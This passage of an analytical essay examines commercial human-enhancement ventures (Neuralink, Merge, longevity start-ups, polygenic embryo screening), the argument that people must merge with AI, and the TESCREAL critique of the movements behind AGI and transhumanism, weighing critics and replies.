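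Merge's founders think electrodes are the wrong tool, because each one picks up only the neurons near it. Another start-up, Aleph, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres deep, but it is poor at detecting when neurons fire. Merge wants to make this activity easier to detect by putting proteins into the neurons, presumably by gene therapy. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* points out that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, one of Merge's founders, expects the work to take many years.

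Ray Kurzweil also joined the business in September 2026, as an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to avoid surgery by having people snort nanoparticles (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

### Longer lives

Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and the drug company AbbVie became its partner the next year. Their best-known clinical trial tested a drug for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Results released in January 2025 showed that the drug did not slow the disease.

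Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, one of the largest sums any biotechnology company has begun with. It works on cellular reprogramming, which builds on Shinya Yamanaka's 2006 finding that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Altos hopes that a weaker dose of these proteins would make, say, a liver cell younger while keeping it a liver cell. Too strong a dose can cause tumours. Altos has no drug on the market.

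Retro Biosciences wants to add ten healthy years to human life. In 2025, it and OpenAI reported that an AI model had redesigned some of Yamanaka's proteins, and that the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fifty-fold. The result is striking, but it came from cells in a laboratory and doesn't show how many years a patient would gain.

Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune in online payments, has spent around $2 million a year on his own body and sells supplements and food under the name Blueprint. He publishes his test results, including estimates of "biological age" based on chemical marks on DNA. But he changes many things at once and has no control group, and nobody has shown that lowering such an estimate makes people live longer. He took the drug rapamycin, which extends the lives of mice, for several years but stopped in 2024 because of side effects.

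Longevity drugs are slow and expensive to test. If 2 per cent of a group of seventy-year-olds die each year and a drug cuts that to 1.8 per cent, then in a five-year trial with 10,000 people on the drug and 10,000 on a placebo, about 868 people on the drug would die, compared with 961 on the placebo. That gap of 93 deaths is only a little over twice what chance would typically produce, so even a trial of this size might miss a useful drug. The FDA also doesn't recognise ageing as a disease, which gives companies another reason to test their drugs on particular illnesses. It has gone further with dogs, accepting in 2025 that a pill from the company Loyal had a reasonable expectation of extending older dogs' lives.

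### Choosing among embryos

Couples having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight also calculate polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease. In 2025 Orchid charged about $2,500 an embryo, Nucleus about $6,000 for a set, and Herasight up to $50,000. Orchid concentrates on disease, while the other two also offer predictions of intelligence.

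The benefit depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts. For a trait such as IQ, the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

expected gain = k × σ × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the trait's variance between people that the score explains. The company has to halve it because full siblings' scores have only about half the variance of unrelated people's. k is how far above the average, in standard deviations, the best of several random draws is likely to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

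With five embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the differences, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × √0.05, or 3.9 IQ points. Other cases work out as follows:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, since the tenth is unlikely to beat the best of the first nine. A genetic score has to become four times as accurate to double the gain. Couples also can't select genes that neither parent has, so even the best embryo is one they could have conceived without selection.

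These figures are also averages, and siblings differ greatly for reasons the score misses. So in the 3.9-point case, the chosen child still has roughly a 35 per cent chance of scoring below the average of the children the couple might have had. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues checked this kind of prediction against 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them. With the scores available then, the researchers expected selection to add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points.

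Scores have improved since, but the table probably still overstates how well they work. Some of the link between a score and intelligence comes from the homes that children with certain genes tend to grow up in, and that part doesn't help in choosing between siblings. Most scores work best for people of European descent. The highest-scoring embryo may also fail to implant. Nobody can check adult outcomes yet, because the first birth after polygenic screening was in 2020.

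For diseases, a large reduction in relative risk can be a small reduction in absolute risk. If selection cuts a 1 per cent risk by 40 per cent, the child's risk falls to 0.6 per cent, and about 250 couples would have to use selection to prevent one case. That may be worth a few thousand dollars to a family in which the disease is common. For most couples the benefit is small, and there is also the objection that selecting children for intelligence resembles eugenics.

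### From the patient to the customer

Neuralink's promoters talk about enhancement, but its trials are for patients. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with quadriplegia, severe speech impairment or severe loss of vision, and none for healthy volunteers. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes seven people in Britain who had little or no ability to use a computer or phone by hand. Yet in January 2026 Musk promised a "cybernetic augment" with three times the capability later that year. He also hopes that Blindsight, an implant for blind people, will one day be better than natural eyesight, though at first it would give them vision like an early Atari game.

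Contrary Research, which writes for investors, expects the company to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once its implants have proved consistently safe in patients. Merge has a similar plan. It will begin with medical trials, and its co-founder Sumner Norman believes that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". He has a point, since electrodes that let a paralysed person move a cursor would also let an able-bodied person move one.

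The two women would not benefit equally, however. Suppose the operation carries a 1 per cent risk of serious bleeding. Someone with ALS who is losing her speech may gladly accept that risk, but her sister would run the same risk for very little benefit. Regulators weigh risk against benefit, so a company has good reason to start with the people who have most to gain. Starting with them also gives the company paid trials, experienced surgeons and years of safety data that it could use later for a wider market.

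In November 2026 the FDA let Neuralink begin LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage study meant to support an application for approval. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this allows the company to test the implant but not to sell it. Even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

Once the FDA approves a product for one use, American doctors may generally prescribe it for others, though the maker may not advertise those uses. The FDA has also approved some medical treatments for use in healthy people. It approved Botox for eye-muscle disorders in 1989 and for frown lines in 2002. In 2003 it extended growth hormone, until then a treatment for children with medical conditions, to healthy children who are very short. Extending a brain implant to healthy people will be harder, because it needs a neurosurgeon,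 a hospital and probably an insurer willing to cover healthy patients.

Healthy Americans can more easily buy the other kinds of enhancement, whose sellers have had to prove less. American companies can sell supplements without first proving that they work, and the FDA doesn't review polygenic embryo tests before clinics use them. British clinics may select embryos only to avoid serious conditions that the regulator has approved for testing, so they can't select for intelligence.

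The Enhanced Games are an attempt to turn human enhancement into a consumer brand. Their founder, the Australian businessman Aron D'Souza, won backing from Thiel for a contest in which athletes may take drugs that other competitions ban. The organisers scheduled the first games for Las Vegas in May 2026, and the company also planned to sell performance treatments to the public. In a time trial in 2025, its swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat the 50-metre freestyle record at the time by two hundredths of a second. The swim was excellent advertising, but it is poor evidence of what the drugs did because he was also wearing a banned suit.

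### Must people merge with AI?

Musk has a more urgent reason for wanting healthy people to have implants. He reportedly wants humans "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and Neuralink is supposed to keep them from being "left behind", according to The Conversation. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People who fall far behind will lose control of their future.
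3. What holds them back is the slow connection between brains and computers.
4. Implants can make that connection much faster, and can do so in time.
5. People with a fast connection would keep up with AI and share in control.

The claim about AI's abilities looked speculative when Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and looks much less so now. The danger of falling behind is harder to assess. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". But whether an AI would try to dominate anything depends on how people build it. If they solve the alignment problem, they may not need implants for protection. Without a solution, connecting people's brains to a dangerous system seems a poor way to protect them.

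Social Capital, an investment firm, puts numbers on the claim about slow connections, writing that the brain takes in about a billion bits per second but can express only about ten. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech also put human behaviour at about ten bits per second, but they concluded that this is roughly how fast people think. If they are right, a faster connection would not help people express their thoughts any faster. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is consistent with their view, though noisy electrodes could also explain why it is no higher.

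A rival company, Paradromics (2026), reported far higher rates of 200 to 230 bits per second in two sheep. That test measured how well an implant picks up sounds played to the animal. It gives little evidence of how fast a person could express what she wants, which is the speed that matters for Musk's argument.

Neuralink has also been slow, implanting a little over 30 people in almost three years. It is trying to speed up by automating more of the surgery and by inserting the threads without cutting away the brain's protective membrane, a method first used in June 2026. But even at a million operations a year, it would need 80 years to reach 1 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come before brain implants are widespread.

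A fast connection between brain and computer would not necessarily give people control. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a strong human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. As the programs improved, the human had less to add, and the same could happen to the biological part of an enhanced mind. But a chief executive directs thousands of people with a few short messages a day, so a slow connection need not prevent control if the recipients want to cooperate.

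Altman avoids some of these problems by defining a merge loosely. He wrote that it had already begun, with phones and social media, and that it might mean electrodes or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". The chatbot version is easy to believe, but it would not prevent the conflict between species that he was worried about. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises him and others for presenting the merge both as a contest for survival and as fate. The two are hard to reconcile, because there is little point in urging people to compete if the result is certain. By May 2026 Altman was describing his aim as building tools to "augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasts with his earlier post.

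### Would anyone be free to refuse?

Alexander Thomas argues that even if enhancement works perfectly, competition under advanced capitalism would turn it from an option into a requirement and widen the gap between those who can pay and those who can't. He criticizes transhumanists for discussing technology as though it were separate from the economy in which companies will develop and sell it.

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for a job worth an extra $100,000. Each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, which has an expected value of $10,000. A $5,000 implant makes an applicant three times as likely to be chosen as any rival without one.

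- If one applicant buys it, her chance rises to 25 per cent, and she is $10,000 better off on average after paying for it.
- If the other nine have bought it, an applicant without one has a chance of under 4 per cent, so it pays her to buy one too.
- Once all ten have bought it, each has a 10 per cent chance again and is $5,000 poorer.

In this example, everyone freely buys an implant that leaves them worse off, and an applicant who can't afford the $5,000 is even worse off. The example shows how free choices could make people more alike. Thomas calls his case against the transhumanist promise of plurality "Transcendent Conformity". Some investors seem to expect this pressure. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says that entrepreneurs and investors anticipate a future in which people will be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their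 brains.

The example works because only one applicant can get the job. An implant that helped its owner do more useful work could also benefit other people, and resistance to cancer would be worth having even if everybody had it. Thomas's argument is therefore strongest for advantages such as height, whose value in a job interview or on a basketball court depends on being taller than somebody else. Intelligence is in between, since a clever person may take a university place from someone else and then invent something that helps them both.

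Transhumanists reply that people own their bodies and have a right to modify them or leave them alone, which they call morphological freedom. This is a good argument against banning implants for adults, but Thomas isn't mainly worried about bans. A right to refuse does little to protect someone who would lose her job for using it. Legislators could strengthen that right by forbidding employers to ask about implants, as American law has done with genetic information since 2008. The argument also applies less well to embryo selection, because the child has to live with the parents' choice.

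Another reply is that prices fall, so the rich only pay for the early, bad versions. Sequencing a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and under $1,000 some twenty years later, which made Orchid possible. But prices don't fall the same way for services that need skilled labour. An American couple can still pay $15,000 or more for one cycle of IVF, nearly fifty years after the first IVF birth, and brain surgery looks more like IVF than like sequencing. A temporary advantage can also last if its first owners use it to buy property or better schooling for their children. James Hughes and other left-leaning transhumanists want public policy to make enhancement widely available, in effect accepting Thomas's point that the market alone might not.

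The strongest reply is that technology can relieve suffering. David Pearce, who thinks only technology can end it, says that "Compassion alone is not enough". Before his implant, Arbaugh felt that he was a burden on his family ("I just draw in resources"), and he later said that he had found work through Neuralink. An argument about job applicants is no reason to deny him that benefit, but it is a reason to consider implants for healthy people separately. We can infer very little from the relief of paralysis about what would happen if healthy people had to compete with one another for the same device. Treatment and enhancement are harder to separate in the case of ageing. Almost everyone eventually suffers from it, and a drug that postponed dementia by ten years would be both a treatment and one of the largest enhancements anyone has proposed.

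## Do these movements form a single ideology?

Musk, Altman and Thiel have each put money into both AI and attempts to change the human body. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think an ideology connects the two kinds of project, though the three men may just like ambitious technology and have the money for it. Gebru and Torres call the ideology TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"), an acronym of seven movements that they treat as one bundle. Torres explained the idea to a general audience in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the two published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, gives their full argument.

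Torres and Gebru both know the movements first-hand. Torres spent about a decade in them as a longtermist before deciding that they were dangerous. Gebru lost her job at Google after criticising large language models. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalls that for years she could avoid people in the movements, until they were funding so much of AI that she no longer could.

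In the order of the acronym, the seven movements are:

- Transhumanism, which wants to overcome biological limits.
- Extropianism, the first organised form of transhumanism, which added a faith in free markets and limitless growth.
- Singularitarianism, which expects self-improving AI to bring about the singularity and hopes to make it go well.
- Cosmism, in the version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2010, which wants people to merge with technology, spread through the universe and eventually re-engineer space and time.
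- Rationalism, the outlook of the LessWrong community.
- Effective altruism, which tries to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which gives priority to the far future.

### The argument

Gebru's research institute summarises the paper in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Its main claim is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". The argument has five premises:

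1. The seven movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics.
2. Their members and funders overlap.
3. They share a vision of the future, in which people or their successors become far more intelligent, stop dying and settle the universe.
4. This vision is a large part of why companies are trying to build AGI.
5. It leads its followers to excuse harm to people alive now.

Each premise could be true without the others. Two movements can share members but have different origins, and a company can harm people without any vision of the future. Refuting one premise therefore does not refute the theory, and evidence for one does little to support the rest.

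### Ancestry in eugenics

Julian Huxley is the best evidence for the first premise. He made the word "transhumanism" widely known in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres divides eugenics into two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children. The second began after genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, when it seemed possible to alter individuals directly, and individuals or parents could make the choice instead of the state. Philosophers call this liberal eugenics, and Torres counts transhumanism as a form of it.

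Critics can object that this is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics and were both committed eugenicists, but using their methods does not make a drug trial eugenic.

Gebru and Torres answer that the old attitudes survive as well as the old ideas. Globaia lists some of their evidence in its digest of their paper. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. One of them, Nick Bostrom, claimed in a message that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and said that the message had never represented his views, but he took no position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation, once tested a system for scoring its contacts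 called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, it would have subtracted points from someone with an IQ of 100.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is weaker evidence. It includes "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity can no longer sustain an advanced civilisation. Torres quotes this passage at length. But Bostrom went on to mostly dismiss the worry, saying that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question moot.

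The ancestry also fits some of the seven movements much better than others. Effective altruists usually trace their ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine in Bengal. Torres points out that Singer also co-wrote a book in the 1980s defending infanticide for some disabled babies, a position many disabled people find abhorrent, but the movement's interest in malaria nets did not come from that book. Rationalists drew heavily on psychologists' studies of bias. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion concerns machines that design machines, so it does not depend on assumptions about human heredity.

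The answer also depends on how eugenics is defined. Some companies let parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence, which fits most definitions of liberal eugenics. Because a patient's children won't inherit a brain implant, it counts as eugenics only if the term covers every attempt to improve a human being.

### Who belongs to the bundle?

These movements share prominent members. Bostrom was an active Extropian, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, helped to found longtermism and knew Goertzel well. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru says she and Torres grouped the movements under one acronym because "they all go to the same conferences, are in each other's movements." The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports her account, since a small circle made the introductions and often supplied the money.

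It is harder to say who else belongs. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article, as a person who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. If "most" means at least four, any two TESCREALists must share at least one ideology, because there are only seven. The looser definition doesn't guarantee any overlap. It would include both an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and buys malaria nets and a cosmist who has joined a transhumanist society, though the two might agree about almost nothing.

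Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint in 2024. He said that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently "great friends with them". He is right that the movement is small, but Goertzel was once director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, so cosmism was not always remote from the people around LessWrong.

The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected from the left in a June 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory because it joins philosophies that contradict each other into one hidden force. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist who wants governments to make enhancement widely available, while many Extropians wanted governments to do as little as possible.

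The comparison to a conspiracy theory is partly fair. Conspiracy theorists often treat a link between two people as evidence of a common purpose, and Torres does the same when Torres accepts "linked to" as enough to make someone a member. But a conspiracy also requires secrecy and a plan, and Gebru and Torres claim neither. Their evidence comes mainly from books, public talks and mailing list archives.

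Torres and Gebru have answered such critics in several ways. According to Globaia, the 2024 paper accepts that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Its claim is about the ideologies that drive the race to build AGI. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres why these ideas deserve attention now. Torres replied that most of the world's many bizarre ideologies have little power, and mentioned Musk's part in the American election. In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the theory "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

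Musk's power is a good reason to study his beliefs, but it doesn't show that a student who gives a tenth of her income to charity shares them. The caveat in the paper is more useful, because it limits the theory to the people who founded and funded AGI companies. The theory would be more convincing if Torres kept to that limit. Lazar's point about history still needs a factual reply.

### From transhumanism to longtermism

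Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued in more detail that effective altruism and transhumanism are one movement. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she called effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists found around 2000 that their libertarian politics and boundless optimism put people off, so they began to present the same goals as humanitarian ones. One of her sources is a 2002 strategy document by Hughes, who later criticized the TESCREAL theory. He advised transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and call for safe technology that everyone could afford.

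Gleiberman identifies two ways of making the humanitarian case. One presented the technologies as a way to save lives. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so a cure for ageing would save more lives than any ordinary charity. The other stressed danger, and its main text is Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which shows how a wish to speed technology up can turn into a wish to make it safe:

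- Settling the nearby galaxies could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. By Bostrom's estimate, settling them one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ lives.
- This seems to mean that people should develop technology as fast as possible.
- But extinction would lose everything, while delay loses only a little. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of it (0.01 × 1 billion).
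- So somebody who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

The paper is strong evidence of continuity, because a transhumanist who accepted its argument could become a longtermist without changing any of her values. Gleiberman also notes that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived longtermist donor, promoted projects from the Extropians' old lists, such as prediction markets and charter cities.

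Continuity between these movements can have more innocent causes than the deceit that "Trojan horse" implies. Yudkowsky turned from building superintelligence to worrying about it because he changed his mind about whether a clever machine would be good, and he eventually lost Thiel's support. Hughes's document shows that one transhumanist recommended a change of image, but not that the later founders of effective altruism were following his advice. Open Philanthropy has also given hundreds of millions of dollars to programmes against malaria and other diseases of the poor, far more than it would probably spend just to disguise other aims.

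### Shared premises and opposite policies

Torres and Gebru argue that even the fiercest opponents in the AI debate want the same future. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone, both imagine immortality, greatly enhanced minds and the settlement of space. In Torres and Gebru's view, the two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill people before that future arrives. Torres also compares effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement that started online in 2022, and calls their visions of the future "more or less identical" in a line that DAIR quotes.

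The writer Ozy Brennan accepted much of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI matters enormously, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel baffling. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look rather similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

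Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Republicans and Democrats debate each other too, but nobody would conclude that they belong to one party. An effective altruist who doesn't want to live forever can still worry about AI because she thinks a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt advanced AI indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of people whom AI could have saved, and calls developing it a moral obligation.

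A shared vision explains why both men think AI is worth arguing about on this scale, and helps explain why neither says much about questions such as whether a hospital should let software decide who gets a kidney. But a legislator can't use the label to predict how a TESCREAList will respond to a bill if one prominent TESCREAList thinks the bill is far too weak and another thinks it will kill people.

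### Does the vision drive the pursuit of AGI?

Goertzel is important to this premise because he helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and co-edited the first book with that title, in 2007. Gebru had not realised how direct the connection was until she read his work. He wanted "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity and not just a tool. Shane Legg, who came from the same circle, co-founded DeepMind, the first well-known company to make AGI its explicit goal.

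In the first Truthdig article, Torres writes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but that the ideology is "no less integral". Judging by the companies' history, this is about right for 2010 and much less so for 2026. DeepMind found its first investor through the Singularity Summit, but by 2026 a company could sell AI models to programmers for billions of dollars, which was reason enough to want better models, whatever it believed about the cosmos.

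The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also say they are aiming for AGI or something beyond it, though their founders were not Extropians or Oxford philosophers. They may have borrowed the goal from OpenAI, in which case the Californian movements influenced them indirectly. But they would also have an obvious commercial reason to copy a successful competitor, regardless of its ideology.

Lazar's complaint about other strands in the history of AI also applies here. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field already hoped that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Several years earlier, Turing had written about machines that might surpass people. The hope of building a general intelligence is therefore at least thirty years older than the Extropians. They and their successors added the belief that it would come soon, that it would decide the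 fate of humanity, and that private donors could influence the outcome.

### Does the vision excuse present harm?

Longtermist arithmetic seems to excuse nearly anything. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the future will hold 10⁵² lives, a number Bostrom has used, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, far too little to measure, would then add 10³⁰ expected lives, more than a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive. If only these numbers mattered, no harm to living people could outweigh even a reduction that small.

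Torres finds this attitude in Bostrom's remark that past disasters such as world wars are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Yudkowsky gave a more chilling example when he was asked how many people he would allow to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population. Torres's broader fear comes from the history of utopian movements, some of which turned violent because their members thought a perfect future justified any means.

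Brennan replies that philosophers discuss repugnant thought experiments all the time and hardly anyone acts on them. Longtermists generally treat arguments about minuscule probabilities as a paradox they ought to solve. People who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and near, so their case doesn't need enormous numbers of future people. A 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is ample reason for someone who believes in that risk to want AI stopped, even if she cares nothing for future generations.

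The same point applies to Yudkowsky's answer. He believes that AGI would kill everybody, so he thinks even a terrible war would save lives if it prevented AGI. He may be badly wrong about the danger, but that would be an error in his forecast more than in his ethics. Brennan adds that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has not explained how anyone would enforce it against an unwilling country without threatening force.

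Gebru's evidence about companies is more concrete. OpenAI's leaders were writing about utopia while workers in Kenya read violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. One worker said that five months of this had damaged his mind so badly that he lost his family. The harm is serious, but longtermism probably did not cause it. Sama, the contractor that employed the workers, had also moderated posts for Facebook in Nairobi, where employees reported similar trauma. Facebook was trying to run a social network cheaply, and that can lead to such treatment without any vision of the far future.

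Gebru could accept this and still say that the vision gives companies a better excuse. She observes that billionaires would rather hear that they must save humanity than that they should give their money to the people they have exploited. This is plausible, and talk of future risk may distract the public from present harm. But to support the fifth premise as she and Torres state it, someone would have to show that companies whose leaders hold the vision treat workers worse, or get away with more, than similar companies whose leaders don't, and nobody has made that comparison.

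### Becker and Ćirković

In a broader critique, *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argued that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are scientifically implausible. He also argued that billionaires like these plans because they turn every problem into a technical one, justify endless growth and promise an escape from death. His account depends less on shared intellectual origins than Gebru and Torres's does, since ideas from different sources could form a single ideology if the same people found them all useful.

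Becker argues instead that the greatest problems facing humanity are "social problems, requiring social solutions". He also attacks the idea of Mars as a refuge, which SpaceX later put in its prospectus with a reference to the dinosaurs. Even if an asteroid as large as the one that killed them were about to hit the Earth, he writes, people would have a better chance of surviving here than at a Mars base like the one Musk wants to build. The impact would probably kill everyone on Earth, but the people on Mars would certainly die without supplies from Earth.

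The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on catastrophic risks with Bostrom in 2008, replied with a furious review, *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026). He accused Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. Ćirković also found it inconsistent for Becker to say that people will never settle space and to warn that trying would drain money from worthier causes.

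It is consistent to argue that superintelligence is impossible and that pursuing it wastes a great deal of money. Calling it impossible while supporting regulation of AI companies would be contradictory only if superintelligence were the sole reason to regulate them. Alchemists could not make gold, but a town might still have had good reason to stop them from dumping mercury into the river.

Ćirković's argument about Mars is stronger. A settlement would depend on Earth at first, but Becker's example doesn't show that it always would. This leaves open how long independence would take, and a settlement that needed supplies from Earth for two centuries would not protect humanity from a disaster on Earth in fifty years. Ćirković also objects that laws and institutions are a kind of technology, drawing on the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with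 the material world". That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on a rocket or a health service.

Becker and Ćirković both draw the boundaries of these movements too widely. Becker's book includes cryptocurrency as well as philosophy and spaceflight. Ćirković defines transhumanism as any thought or action that assumes people can rationally improve the human condition by solving problems, which would include nearly every engineer and public-health official.

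### Do promoters want to replace humanity?

Torres has more recently accused parts of Silicon Valley of "human extinctionist preferences", in the words of the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of a podcast interview. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the accused want to happen to ordinary people. They might want people to transform themselves into posthumans, want unmodified people to live alongside posthumans or intelligent machines, or be content for machines to replace people altogether. Only the last of these is clearly a wish for extinction, and someone can predict that outcome without wanting it.

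Thiel's critics often cite his June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Asked again, he said yes. He then explained that he also wanted radical change, and that the transhumanist ideal was to turn the natural body into an immortal one. He complained that present-day medicine changes people too little. The pause was odd, but the rest of the answer is about transforming people who already exist, and his wish to live for ever is hard to reconcile with support for human extinction.

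Musk's remarks are mostly predictions. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. In April 2025 he posted that it increasingly appeared to be true, without the word "unfortunately". Although he may have done more than most people to bring superintelligence closer, Musk has consistently presented replacement as a danger, even if the later post could pass for approval when read alone. He has said that he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page partly because Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds, and he promotes Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI.

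Some people come close to welcoming the replacement of humans by machines. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for, rather than fear, an inevitable succession from humanity to AI. The founders of effective accelerationism wrote that they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and added that this set them apart from transhumanists. The charge fits them fairly well but is a poor description of the seven movements as a group. Yudkowsky, whom Torres regards as a leading TESCREAList, has spent years trying to stop machines from replacing people.

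Ćirković argues that new forms of life needn't replace old ones. He is mainly responding to the critic Adam Kirsch, who had grouped transhumanists with environmentalists who would like humanity to disappear. He notes that simple bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and that lizards and birds survived the rise of mammals. These examples show that coexistence is possible, but they are less comforting than he suggests. When oxygen built up in the atmosphere, microbes that could not tolerate it probably lost most of the Earth's surface, and their descendants now live in places such as mud and intestines. The other human species all disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread. Survival is also a low standard, because a species can survive without having any say in its own future, like Bostrom's gorillas.

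Ćirković also unintentionally gives Torres's charge some support. He writes that a world without humans need not be a world without human values, and that "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace, not turning into "something different and better". Similarly, Bostrom's 2003 paper describes an existential catastrophe as the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of its potential, so it would not count as one if posthumans flourished after the last human died. An author can use this definition without wanting that outcome. But the definition leaves out whether people's grandchildren are among the survivors, which most people would care about very much.

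### What does the acronym predict?

Financial interest explains a lot about AI companies, so a theory about ideology should predict something that financial interest doesn't. It does for the early years. In 2010 an investor who cared only about returns would probably have turned DeepMind down, while one who believed in the singularity was more likely to invest. Financial interest also wouldn't lead anyone to expect donors with stakes in AI companies to fund research into whether AI will kill everyone.

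The theory is worse at predicting what people want governments to do. It gives Andreessen and Yudkowsky the same label, so it can't account for their different views. Andreessen's finances do predict his view, because his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money from a long pause. As more companies make money from AI, belief also becomes less necessary to explain why they build it.

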